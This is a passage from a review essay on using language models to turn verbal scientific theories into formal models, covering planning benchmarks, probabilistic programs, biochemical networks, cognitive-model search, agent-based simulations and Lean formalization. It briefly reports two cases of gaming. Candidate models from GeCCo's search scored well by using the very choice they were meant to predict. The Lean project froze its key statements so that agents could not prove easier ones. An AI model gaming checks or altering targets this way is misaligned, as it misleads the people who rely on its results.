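One common benchmark, Text2World, has 103 planning domains with English descriptions. Its "executability" score measures only whether a file parses and passes a validator, so both faulty versions of the centrifuge would pass. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a stricter test that runs plans for 23 domains in a simulator. This would expose the missing lid precondition as soon as a plan relied on the omission. It would still miss any mistake that none of the test problems exercises.

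The descriptions are also much more complete than ordinary prose. For *PDDLCoder*, people wrote the domain descriptions and a few problem descriptions. A language model wrote the other problem descriptions from the PDDL files, with instructions to preserve every object, the initial state and the goal. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) supplies a list of named actions, in some settings with their preconditions and effects spelled out in English. Its system also gets feedback from plans known to be correct, which are available only if a correct model already exists. Many of the domains are also public, so a language model may have memorized the answers. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), for example, uses ten domains from the International Planning Competition.

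*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses more realistic inputs. Employees of a company wrote 90 goals, more than half of them with no experience of PDDL and without seeing the formal model. PDDL can't express 45 of the 90. For the robot above, "keep the samples cool" would be such a goal, because no fact in the model concerns temperature. A translator that always returns well-formed PDDL will get all such goals wrong, and most benchmarks don't check for this.

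### Agent2World

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *AGENT2WORLD*, tested one system on both PDDL and Python simulators. Several agents share the work:

1. A researcher agent lists what the description leaves out, searches the web for it and writes a fuller specification.
2. A developer agent writes the model and runs it to fix crashes.
3. One testing agent writes unit tests, which are short programs that each check a single behaviour. Another plays with the model, trying actions and looking for unreachable goals or inconsistent states.
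4. The developer gets the test results and revises the model, for two or three rounds.

The table compares this system with a single attempt by the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

| Benchmark | Measure | Single attempt | Agent2World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2World (103 planning domains) | Files that parse and validate | 46% | 93% |
| | Match with the expert's preconditions (F1) | 0.34 | 0.64 |
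| CWMB, environments with discrete actions | Accuracy one step ahead | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| | Planner's return | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| CWMB, environments with continuous actions | Accuracy one step ahead | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| | Planner's return | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| ByteSized32 (32 text games) | Games that run without errors | 76% | 90% |
| | Action sequences judged physically sensible | 7% | 48% |
| | Games that can be won | 14% | 15% |

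Most of the improvement on Text2World seems to come from getting more files to run. A file that doesn't run seems to score zero on everything else, so the score for preconditions goes up whenever more files run. Dividing that score by the share of files that ran gives 0.68 for Agent2World and 0.75 for the single attempt. Agent2World's lower figure doesn't show that repair made any translation worse, because the extra files probably come from harder domains.

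A training experiment gave a similar result. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,526 repair histories that ended in a formal model passing the tests. After training, 45% of its planning files ran, up from 28%, but its score for preconditions rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

CWMB, the Code World Models Benchmark, comes closer to testing a world model. The system writes a Python program for each of 18 environments, and the evaluators ask the program what happens after a given action. It earns a third of a point for the right next state, a third for the right reward and a third for knowing whether the episode has ended. A planner then uses the program to choose actions in the real environment. Its return is

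```
R = (return with the generated model − return of random actions)
    / (return with the true environment − return of random actions)
```

so 0 is no better than acting at random and 1 is as good as planning with the true environment.

Models with similar one-step accuracy can produce very different returns. With discrete actions, Agent2World and two older systems all had one-step accuracies between 0.90 and 0.92, but their returns were 0.83, 0.68 and 0.54. A planner looks several steps ahead and chooses the actions with the highest predicted return, so it will exploit a rare mistake that makes a bad action look good. Such a mistake barely changes the average accuracy over ordinary steps.

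With continuous actions, the accuracy of 0.36 is only slightly above the 0.33 that a program would score if it got every state and reward wrong but always correctly predicted whether the episode had ended. The scoring formula gives no credit for near misses, which is a strict standard for continuous quantities, and the return of 0.31 shows that the programs are of some use. The low accuracy still matters because these environments most resemble the differential equations of natural science and make up two-thirds of the benchmark.

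Hu and colleagues also removed one agent at a time. Without the researcher, accuracy with discrete actions fell only from 0.92 to 0.88, but the return fell from 0.83 to 0.44. So the facts missing from the description affected few steps but had a large effect on the return. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fill gaps in scientific papers, but the environments are existing pieces of software, and the researcher is instructed to identify the exact version and look for authoritative sources. Hu and colleagues blocked the benchmark's own code and some related websites, but other documentation remained. A rate constant omitted from a paper may not be documented anywhere.

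The types of remaining errors changed during repair. After the first draft, the most common problems in CWMB were functions with the wrong inputs or outputs, and only two of the 18 programs had wrong dynamics. After one round of repair, eight did, presumably because wrong predictions only show up once a program runs. After the third round, two still did. That last count must miss many errors in dynamics, given the low accuracy with continuous actions.

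The text games also ran more often than they were correct. Nine in ten ran, but GPT-4o judged only about half of the sampled action sequences physically sensible, and an agent could win about one game in seven. The figure for winnable games is the least reliable, because automatic and human judgements agree poorly on whether a game can be won.

GPT-4.1 mini was a small model even in 2025, so current systems would surely score higher. But the design uses the same model for every role, so even a better model that misreads the description may write the same mistake into both the program and the tests.

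Planning domains and games also have a correct answer that software can look up. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, notes that simulators can often check predictions about physical systems such as robots, but scientific models typically need experiments because the mechanisms they describe are only partly known.

### Sentences as probabilistic programs

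Probabilistic programs can express uncertainty, which PDDL as used in these benchmarks cannot. Each run makes random choices and produces one way the world could be, so many runs produce a distribution. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, proposed translating ordinary English into such programs. General assumptions become definitions, observations become conditions that a run must satisfy, and questions become queries.

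Their main example is a tug-of-war tournament. The researchers wrote the basic model by hand: each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, translated sentences about who had beaten whom into conditions that the simulated tournaments had to meet. To estimate whether a newcomer, Gabe, would beat Josh, who had won several matches, the program simulated 1,000 tournaments that met these conditions. It gave Gabe a 23.9% chance.

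The method can also handle the ambiguity in the epidemic sentence about "people they meet". Suppose that either reading is equally likely, and a report adds: "An infected traveller came to a village of 300, but no epidemic followed." What is R0 in the town of 2,000? Written informally, the program is

```
fixed       = flip(0.5)                            assumption
R0(N)       = 3 if fixed, otherwise 0.003 × N      assumption
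dies_out(N) = flip(1/R0(N)) if R0(N) > 1,
              otherwise true                       assumption
condition:    dies_out(300)                        observation
query:        R0(2000)                             question
```

where flip(p) is true with probability p. The third line uses a standard result: with a constant recovery rate, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out by chance with probability 1/R0.

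If the program runs 1,200 times, contacts are fixed in about 600 runs. R0 is then 3, and the outbreak dies out in a third of these runs, or 200. In the other 600, contacts grow with population, so R0 in the village is only 0.9 and the outbreak always dies out. Inference discards the 400 runs with an epidemic because they contradict the report. Of the 800 that remain, 600 have growing contacts, so there is a 75% chance that R0 in the town is 6 and a 25% chance that it is 3.

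The program keeps both readings and uses the evidence to weigh them. But the 0.5 in the first line isn't in the text, and the result depends on it. If the translator had given growing contacts a 10% chance at the start, the same observation would have raised that chance to only 25%.

Wong, Grand and colleagues had the same problem. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60, "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9 and "several of the faculty" into at least three people. They call the choice of such thresholds arbitrary but find Codex's choices reasonable. An expert can at least see these thresholds and change them.

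The 2023 examples are demonstrations, with no success rate given. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) tests a fuller version, in which the language model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes the whole program, including the basic model. It first translates the observations and questions, then writes out the background knowledge it identifies as relevant, lists which quantities depend on which, and finally turns all of this into code.

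People and programs estimated things like an athlete's strength or the result of the next match from the same short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first experiment, the stories explained how strength and effort determine the result. In the second, they mentioned the relevant factors but not how they combine. The third added comments from other participants, such as that somebody had taken an energy drink. In all three experiments, the programs' answers resembled people's about as closely as people's answers resembled one another's.

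Llama answering directly, without a program, did about as well on biathlon but worse on canoe racing, and clearly worse once the stories contained unexpected details. It often gave too much weight to surprises. One loss by a fast athlete could cancel or reverse its estimate of who was faster, even when all the other results suggested that athlete was faster. A program that explicitly represents bad luck or low effort handles this better.

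But the experiments checked the programs against human opinion rather than real races, so they can't show whether the programs' assumptions about canoe racing are true. The translations also contained mistakes that didn't stop the code from running. In some cases the background description made the winner depend on a team's *average* speed, but the program didn't compute an average. The programs also often left out the effect of a pulled shoulder on later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for reasoning about time. The system accepted the first program that ran and returned an answer, so it had no way to reject programs with these mistakes.

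The programs also varied too little. People gave noticeably different answers to the detailed and the vague stories, but the programs' answers to the two were highly correlated. If a language model keeps filling gaps in the same way, it will produce too narrow a range of interpretations, even if each program represents uncertainty carefully.

### Networks inside cells

Cell biology offers a harder standard, because experimenters have already published what happens when they disturb a cell. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (*eLife*, 2026), Tewari, Dahl and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on three signalling networks that biologists had assembled by hand from the literature. The networks cover heart muscle cell enlargement (hypertrophy), fibroblast activation and the response of heart muscle cells to stretching.

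The language models received a list of genes and other components and a word or two about the setting, but no papers. They had to identify which components directly stimulate or inhibit which others, 20 at a time. The test therefore measures recall of the literature, whereas INDRA translates sentences. Each language model produced each network ten times.

Software then converted the networks into simplified differential equations that need no measured rate constants. The researchers simulated disturbances, such as adding a hormone, and compared the results with published experiments not used to build the curated models.

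| Network | Reactions recalled | Correct predictions, generated models | Correct predictions, curated model | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 38–64% | 6–33% | 95% | 114 |
| Fibroblast activation | 24–60% | 17–22% | 82% | 83 |
| Response to stretching | 29–65% | 6–15% | 77% | 171 |

The poor predictions are striking because invented reactions can't have caused them. Before running the models, the researchers deleted every generated reaction that wasn't in the curated network, leaving only part of that network. Keeping the extra reactions made little difference, except for fibroblasts, where it improved the predictions substantially. Some of these "false positives" may be real interactions that the curators left out.

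Holes do so much harm because a signal has to get all the way through. Suppose a hormone affects a gene through a chain of five reactions, and the language model recalls each with probability 0.64, independently. The chance that the whole chain survives is

```
0.64^5 ≈ 0.11
```

Keeping a five-step chain intact 95% of the time would require about 99% recall per reaction. Parallel routes in real networks help, but the gaps were clustered. The language models did well near the cell surface, where hormones bind to their receptors, and on well-known pathways shared by many kinds of cell. They did badly on the control of genes at the far end. Many of the experiments measure those genes, so if the last link is missing, the generated model can't predict the result even when the rest of the pathway is correct.

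An earlier version of the study supports this explanation. Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman (2025), in *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, ran the same tests on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. Between the two versions, the best recall on any network rose from 58% to 65%, and the best predictive accuracy from 26% to 33%. The lowest accuracy on each of the three networks, however, was identical in both versions (6.14%, 16.87% and 5.81%). These look like floors, because a model in which the signal never arrives predicts no change and is right only in the few experiments where nothing changed. Guessing at random between up, down and no change would score about 33%, so the weakest models are probably predicting no change almost every time.

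Tewari, Dahl and colleagues also tested language models on the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, one of the best-studied systems in biology. The models recovered 64% to 91% of the 66 reactions that have an associated gene. The researchers supplied the remaining reactions, including the one that represents growth. They then used flux balance analysis to predict whether *E. coli* could live on each of 14 foods, such as glucose or acetate. This method assumes that the cell makes each substance exactly as fast as it uses it, and finds the reaction rates that give the fastest growth.

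Most of the generated networks had no feasible solution or predicted no growth on anything. A few from Gemini and Claude did nearly as well as the curated model. A network with 91% recall is missing only six reactions, but metabolism is a chain of conversions, so predicted growth is zero if one of the six is the only way to make an essential substance.

The scoring method also explains some of the gap. A reaction counted as recovered if its ingredients, products and quantities matched the reference, even if the language model was wrong about whether it was reversible. The simulation did use that judgement, so a network could get full credit for a reaction and still be unable to run it in the direction the cell needs. The matching may also have been too strict. GPT-5.2 Pro was marked as missing two textbook steps of glycolysis, possibly because reversible reactions written in the opposite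 direction from the reference counted as missing.

The study is strong evidence that a model can have mostly correct parts and still not work. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do in cell biology now, because newer language models exist and the three it tested had no access to papers, couldn't run their networks and got no feedback. An agent that could simulate a hormone's effects, detect that no gene responded and search for the missing link would probably do much better.

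### Choosing models by how well they fit

An agent with access to the experimental results could go further and keep whichever model fits them best. Psychologists have tried this with cognitive models, which are equations for how people learn, remember and choose. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes GeCCo, a system built for decision making, learning, planning and working memory. GeCCo gives a language model the instructions for a psychological task, data from participants and a template function, and the language model proposes cognitive models in code. Rmus and colleagues conclude that these models rival or surpass the best in the literature. *Discovering symbolic cognitive models* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with an evolutionary search over programs, using data from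 three species on a reward-learning task.

A common score for such models is the Bayesian information criterion,

```
BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)
```

where k is the number of free parameters, n the number of choices and L the probability that the model gave to the choices people actually made. Lower is better. The first term penalises complicated models, but nothing in the formula checks whether a model is a sensible account of the mind, or even whether it is playing fair.

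Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks. On each task, only three of the five winning models were valid. Some of the invalid models used a participant's response to predict that same response. Others got the probabilities wrong, for example by giving the choices probabilities that didn't add up to one. Their own system, DisCo, produced valid models every time, which is unsurprising because it rejects candidates for most of these kinds of error.

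In the more informative experiment, the researchers switched off DisCo's safeguards on a planning task. With all safeguards on, the average BIC was 221. It improved to 199 without the check for rule-breaking, and to 158 when the researchers also stopped removing redundant parameters. At most about 2.5% of the accepted candidates in any condition used the choice they were meant to predict, and up to 18% gave different outputs for identical inputs. Because the search keeps the best-scoring of 200 candidates, one such candidate is enough to produce a very good score.

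The parameters can lose their meaning at the same time. One of them, β, measures how consistently a person picks the option that looks best. In the runs that Kwon and colleagues show with the check on, people with higher IQs had higher values of β. In one run without the check, the BIC was far better (173), but people with higher IQs had lower values of β.

Models that fit the data used to select them can also fit new data poorly. On the memory task, where lower scores are better, GeCCo's valid models scored about 838 on new participants, compared with 56 for DisCo's. Tossing a coin for each of the roughly 50 choices would score about 69. Kwon and colleagues think the difference arises partly because GeCCo chose its models using all the data, whereas DisCo fitted each model to the first half of a person's choices and evaluated it on the second half. The final test used DisCo's procedure,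 which gave DisCo an advantage.

Even a model that legitimately scores well on new participants needn't be faithful to a theory, because the text that GeCCo receives describes only the task and not how people perform it. If someone supplied a theory but still selected models by fit, the search would reward any program that departed from the theory in a way that fit the data better, much as refitting improved the atenolol model's score.

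A good fit also doesn't establish what will happen under new conditions. In DisCo's learning task, participants choose among three options, and the best one changes every 15 trials. The standard model attributes differences between people to how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. DisCo found a model that fits somewhat better and attributes them to how quickly people forget the options they haven't been choosing. This model predicts that the longer an option has gone unchosen, the longer people will take to return to it once it becomes the best. Changing the best option every 60 trials instead of every 15 would be a good test of that prediction. The participants held back for the final evaluation did the original task, so their choices are little help in predicting what people would do in the new one.

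## Repeated-translation experiments: one theory, several models

Many theories in the social sciences exist only in words. Cognitive dissonance theory, for example, predicts that people change attitudes that conflict with their past behavior. As *From work stress to disease* points out, the theory doesn't specify whether attitudes change at a constant speed or quickly at first and then more slowly. Anyone who formalizes it has to choose. Researchers can find out how much such choices matter by formalizing the same theory several times and comparing the results.

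### Three versions of planned behaviour

Under Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour (1991), people act on intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, social norms and how much control they think they have. In *One Theory*, Muelder and Filatova (2018) compared three formal versions of the theory in an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who follow rules and influence one another. In their model, 5,800 households in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen decide every six months, for 15 years, whether to install solar panels.

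The researchers developed one version themselves and adapted the other two from published models. All three used the same local data and the same four considerations: payback time, carbon savings, how many neighbours have panels, and comfort. They differed in where perceived control enters the model and in what makes a household decide.

| Version | Perceived control | Decision | Final adoption | Adoption if some households misjudge the payback |
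|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muelder and Filatova's own | A random affordability check, before anything else | Choose the higher score, panels or no panels | 91% | 91% |
| Adapted from Schwarz and Ernst | One part of the panels' score | Choose the higher score | 75% | 77% |
| Adapted from Rai and Robinson | A check that compares income with payback, before anything else | Install if the score passes a fixed threshold | 58% | 98% |

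Muelder and Filatova ran each version 50 times, and adoption barely varied between runs, so chance can't explain the differences between versions. The last column matters most for policy because it shows the effect of giving every household accurate information. This would cut adoption from 98% to 58% in the third version but make almost no difference in the other two. A council deciding whether to pay for an information campaign would get different advice depending on which version its consultants had written.

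Part of the reason is probably that the code gives misinformed households a new misjudgement every six months, so a household that would always fail the check with accurate information gets many chances to pass it by mistake. A 10% chance at each of 30 steps gives a 96% chance of passing at least once. Adoption in the third version also rises unexpectedly, to as much as 81%, when searching for information costs money. The formula for the check, as printed, would explain this. A household passes if its income score is higher than its payback score, so a worse payback makes the check easier to pass. The largest disagreement in the experiment may therefore come from one doubtful formula and have little to do with any ambiguity in Ajzen's theory.

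Muelder and Filatova also doubt that any of the three versions is fully faithful. Ajzen's concept is *perceived* control, which includes people's confidence in their own abilities, but all three models use whether a household can actually afford the panels. Some of the difference between the models' results also comes from numbers the theory doesn't supply. Changing one threshold in the third version changed its results by almost 97%. The experiment shows that modellers who start from the same theory and data can disagree about policy, but it can't separate the effect of vague wording from the effects of misreading and arbitrary numbers.

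Smaldino's *How to Translate a Verbal Theory Into a Formal Model* offers ten lessons and discusses why it is hard for modellers and non-modellers to collaborate. *VISA* (He, 2026) credits Smaldino with identifying many decisions that modellers make implicitly during translation. Muelder and Filatova sort such decisions into four kinds: which factors to include, how to measure each one, how to combine them, and what data to use. Even the choice of data can matter. In the third version, changing only the shape of the distribution of misjudgements, with the average held fixed, moved adoption between 82% and 98%.

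*Formalizing the Theory of Planned Behavior in Agent-Based Models, Literature review* (2024) found that modellers still formalize the theory in different ways, depending on their research questions and the data they have.

### 320 programs from five accounts

Three versions are too few to measure how much translations vary, and repeating the job hundreds of times is too expensive with human modellers but not with language models. Panossian (2026), in *Transformed in Translation*, analysed 320 programs that two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, wrote from five short accounts of how the mind works. In one account, people weigh evidence by its reliability, and in another, they gather evidence until it passes a threshold. Each language model translated each account 32 times, once in each of two page layouts in each of 16 randomized blocks.

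Every program consists of 11 equations that turn 40 inputs, such as the current state and the evidence, into responses, such as a change in belief. The grammar is narrow. An equation is a constant plus at most six terms from a list of 823, each of which is an input or a product of two inputs:

```
response = 3 + 8·x4 − 5·x7·x12
```

There are still more than 400 trillion ways to choose six terms for one equation. All 320 programs were well-formed at the first attempt.

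Panossian trained a simple statistical classifier to identify which account a program was based on and which translator wrote it, using measurements of the program's size and of how its outputs respond to its inputs. On blocks it hadn't seen, the classifier picked the right account for 78.8% of programs (guessing would get 20%) and the right translator for 96.3% (guessing would get 50%). The translators thus wrote recognisably different programs even though they had to use the same restricted language.

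Much of that signature is program size. Measures such as the number of terms alone identified the translator 94.7% of the time and the account 75.6% of the time. The programs also behaved differently, since measurements of how they respond identified the translator 93.8% of the time. A difference in size alone would be fairly harmless, because two programs of different lengths can behave alike.

A classifier can identify the translator with high accuracy by combining many weak clues, even if the translator doesn't determine most of what a program does. On average, the account explained 7.6% of the variation in the response measurements, the translator explained 6.9%, and differences between blocks explained 4.4%, leaving 81% unexplained. Much of the rest is probably variation between attempts by the same language model. If so, asking the same model again may change the result more than switching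 to the other model.

In the trial that produced the programs, reported in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM…*, Panossian (2026) also compared them more directly by changing their inputs and recording how the outputs changed. If translation preserved the theory well, GPT-4.1's and GPT-5.4's programs for the same account should respond more alike than their programs for different accounts. They did in 47% to 52% of comparisons, about what chance would give. Replacing the responses with ranks, which limits the influence of very large ones, didn't improve the result.

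This seems to me the most worrying result of the experiment. Some of the tests changed pairs of inputs in ways that the accounts don't cover, and two translators can reasonably differ there. But someone who ran only one of the programs couldn't know that its prediction came from such a gap.

### Changing the update rule

The programs specify a response to the current state, but not how that response changes the next state. To simulate anything over time, somebody has to add an update rule. Panossian kept all 320 programs fixed and tried 33 settings from five families of rules. Three of the rules are, in simplified form,

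```
free:      next x = x + h·r(x)
bounded:   the same, but x can't pass a fixed limit
leaky:     next x = x + h·r(x) − λ·(x − x0)
```

where r is the program's response, h is the step size, x0 is the starting state and λ is the strength of the pull back towards it.

Suppose a program always responds with 0.1, x starts at zero, and h = 1. Under the free rule, x reaches 60 after 600 updates and keeps growing. With a limit of 1, x reaches 1 after ten updates and stays there. With a leak of λ = 0.2, x settles at 0.5, where the leak cancels the response. A psychologist could describe the same program as a model of runaway belief or of stable belief, depending on the update rule, which is not part of the program.

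The real programs were similarly sensitive. Under a free rule with feedback, raising the step size from 0.25 to 1 increased the share of runs that escaped from 56% to 91%. With a limit added, the share that got stuck at the boundary rose from 30% to 69%.

The programs might keep the same order across settings even if their absolute outcomes change, as might be expected. Panossian therefore ranked the programs under each setting and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of settings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

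| Outcome used for ranking | Median correlation | Pairs of settings compared, out of 528 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the final state | 0.73 | 528 |
| Share of runs that escape | 0.58 | 66 |
| Contact with the boundary | 0.38 | 325 |
| Share of runs that settle | 0.05 | 253 |

The missing pairs are those in which every program tied under at least one setting. The programs rank in a broadly similar order by the size of their final states under most rules, although only 38% of pairs had a correlation above 0.8. Their ranking by how reliably they settle is almost unrelated from one rule to the next.

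Panossian chose update rules that differed from one another, and none of them came from the accounts. This part of the study therefore measures how much an unstated choice *could* matter. A translator asked for a complete model might pick the same rule every time, which would increase agreement without giving the rule any more support in the text.

The experiment has a narrower basis than the number of programs suggests. Only two of the 25 statements in the accounts express core claims from the literature. Panossian wrote the rest to connect the theories to the available variables or to make the accounts easier to tell apart. Both translators came from the same company. The grammar is also too restricted for real psychology, since a search of 68 published models found none that it could represent exactly. Nobody checked whether any of the 320 programs was faithful to its account, so we don't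 know how many are legitimate readings and how many are mistakes.

### Carrying several translations forward

A world model built from one translation per theory shows none of this variation. An alternative is to keep several translations and report the range of their predictions, as in the epidemic example with its four models. Panossian proposes reviewing the candidates for faithfulness, then freezing them, finding interventions for which their predictions differ, and testing those predictions against new evidence.

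Recording solar panel adoption in Dalfsen might not separate the three versions, because a modeller could tune each version's thresholds and weights to match the data. Running an information campaign in some randomly chosen towns would be a better test. The third version predicts that adoption will end up much lower in those towns than elsewhere, while the other two predict almost no difference. Ecologists have a similar practice. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* has researchers write a formal model for each rival hypothesis, and warns that verbal models don't always have an obvious mathematical counterpart.

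If two formal versions of a theory are provably equivalent, they can be merged without an experiment, because no observation could distinguish them and a world model needs only one. In *Co-Linguistics* (2026), linguists asked Claude to check equivalence results among five theories of presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted ("she stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke).

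Not every open choice needs its own model either. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 language models repeatedly choose between two letters and earn points for matching a partner. In their main version, 35% of runs settled on the letter M. In six other versions, each changing one choice that a reader of the main text could reasonably make differently, between 30% and 55% did. A seventh version departed from the original paper's instructions by having the language model answer as the player instead of predicting the player's move as an outside observer. All 20 of its runs settled on M, about three times faster. So misreading one sentence changed the result far more than any of the reasonable choices did. But with only 20 runs per version, the experiment could have missed quite large effects of those choices.

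Keeping a set of models also has drawbacks. Twenty independent choices with two options each produce over a million models, so a modeller has to find out early which choices affect the question. Reviewing the models also takes a lot of work, since Panossian's 320 programs contain 3,520 equations. Without review, mistranslations would needlessly widen the range of predictions.

A set of translations doesn't show how likely each one is to be correct. If 30 of 32 programs include a particular feedback loop, the count shows what the translator tends to write, and the other two programs may still be right. Panossian also distinguishes how often a program is generated from how likely it is to be correct. New evidence can rule out candidate programs, but it can't add an interpretation that no translator produced.

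### Asking authors for stricter descriptions

Another remedy is to have authors remove the ambiguity before anyone translates their work. The most widely used standard for agent-based models, ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), gives authors a set of headings to fill in with prose. The VISA protocol (He, July 2026) replaces the prose with eight tables of symbols. One table lists which individuals can observe which variables of others, and another gives the order in which everything happens. Software then checks the tables against 19 consistency rules, such as whether the schedule covers the model's functions, and a language model can generate code from the tables.

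He tested VISA on three models by other researchers. Two could be rebuilt from their VISA tables in a different programming language. The third, an industrial model, passed all 19 rules but couldn't be reproduced, because it depended on proprietary software for movement and on unavailable data. This is evidence that the tables can hold a complete model, and that passing the rules doesn't guarantee that a model is complete. To show that VISA reduces disagreement, somebody would have to give several independent readers the same model in VISA and in ordinary prose, and compare what they build.

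Panossian's trial is the closest thing to such a comparison, and its results are mostly negative. Half of the 320 translations started from connected prose, and the other half from the same statements under the labels "hold fixed", "intervene" and "required direction". The labels didn't make the two translators' programs for an account recognisably alike, but they did bring the programs closer on one measure, the response to changing two inputs at once. The distance fell by roughly 40% on one scale but only about 7% on the other, and Panossian had no prior reason to prefer either scale. Support for the hypothesis required all 108 preregistered criteria to pass, and 19 did. VISA could still work better, because it prompts authors for information they might otherwise omit, whereas the labels only rearranged the wording.

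Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations that use language models as the simulated people. They judged that the papers did not fully determine 77% of the details about how prompts are built and answers are processed, and that no paper fully specified its main call to the language model. One person did all the scoring, and the team says it hasn't yet shown that its own proposed standard improves reconstruction.

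Authors also have to be willing to use a standard. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (Siebers and Frantz, 2026) identifies effort as the main obstacle and tests whether language models could do the work. Four language models filled in a questionnaire about how one published model used data. Their answers averaged 0.67 on a measure of content overlap (maximum 1) for questions about what the modellers did, but 0.47 for questions about why. The measure doesn't show which answers were right, but the results suggest that software is least dependable on the questions a paper is most likely to leave unanswered, which are better put to the author.

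Even a perfect standard would not solve the solar-panel problem. All three versions could probably be written as valid VISA tables, because each is a definite model. The tables would make it much easier to see that one version treats control as a check and another as part of a score. But which one Ajzen meant is a question about the theory, and Muelder and Filatova recommend that modellers settle such questions with psychologists. They also propose a shared library of reviewed code for each theory, and expect it to contain several versions of the same theory.

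## Case reports from mathematics: large formalizations in Lean

Mathematicians already have Mathlib, a shared, reviewed library covering much of their subject, and automatic translation has gone further in mathematics than in any other field. In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that a language model had perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problem statements into Isabelle, a proof assistant older than Lean. The statements were usually a few sentences long and did not include solutions. In 2026, Armstrong described in *Autoformalization is now very easy* formalizing a 145-page research paper, including its proofs, in about 36 hours.

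### From a paper to accepted Lean code

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. In this one, the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement. "Even" comes from Mathlib and means that a number equals r + r for some r. The proof takes a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b, uses a + b as half of m + n, and calls a routine named omega to check the arithmetic. If an agent used a·b instead, Lean would reject the last line and show the equation it couldn't prove, which would help the agent find the mistake.

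A research paper needs thousands of statements like this, many of them about objects that Mathlib doesn't define. Armstrong and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describe similar ways of producing them:

1. **Choose a proof.** Armstrong collects several published proofs of a theorem. One agent recommends the easiest to formalize, a second audits the recommendation, and a third writes an outline.
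2. **Draw a graph.** An orchestrating agent breaks the proof into definitions, lemmas and theorems, and records which depend on which.
3. **Freeze the important statements.** The agents write these in Lean first. After that no agent can change them, so none can make its job easier by proving something else.
4. **Prove the pieces in parallel.** Each worker agent takes a statement, writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If Mathlib lacks a definition or lemma, the agents build it.
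5. **Check the whole.** Lean checks every step. Separate software confirms that the final theorem is the intended one and that the proof adds no axioms and leaves no gaps.

Armstrong runs up to 12 workers at a time, and most of them can be cheap models. About 80% of what the cheapest model writes is correct, and stronger models repair the rest.

Keeping the agents organised is harder. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Every statement has a description in English, so agents can search for an existing lemma instead of proving it again. Before an agent worked on a statement,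 other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements early.

Lean's error messages help language models prove many more theorems. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave two models 230 theorems whose statements experts had already written in Lean. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol proved six and Gemini 3.7 Flash proved three. When they could run Lean and revise their proofs, they proved 163 and 148, respectively.

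### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on extensive earlier work. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began formalizing a proof in Lean. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, puts Buzzard's grant at about £934,000 over five years and notes that the project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

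Anthropic's agents started on August 7, 2026 and finished on August 17. Their proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. On the fifth morning, the agents' plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the deepest ingredients of the proof, but they finished it that evening.

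According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, such as which theorem to finish soon. The agents built on human work, adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and another one. The demonstration was not cheap, since the agents used about six billion output tokens from an internal model.

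The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about formalization. His view is fair, because no specialist seriously doubted the theorem.

The formalization is also only a loose translation. The agents followed a published account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, but proved its deep theorems only in the special cases they needed. Claude reread the finished argument for Mazur's theorem and concluded that it followed a 1977 paper, not the 1978 paper that Claude thought people usually cite. Asher compared the code with its sources and found that the Lean statements often specialise or repackage results from the literature.

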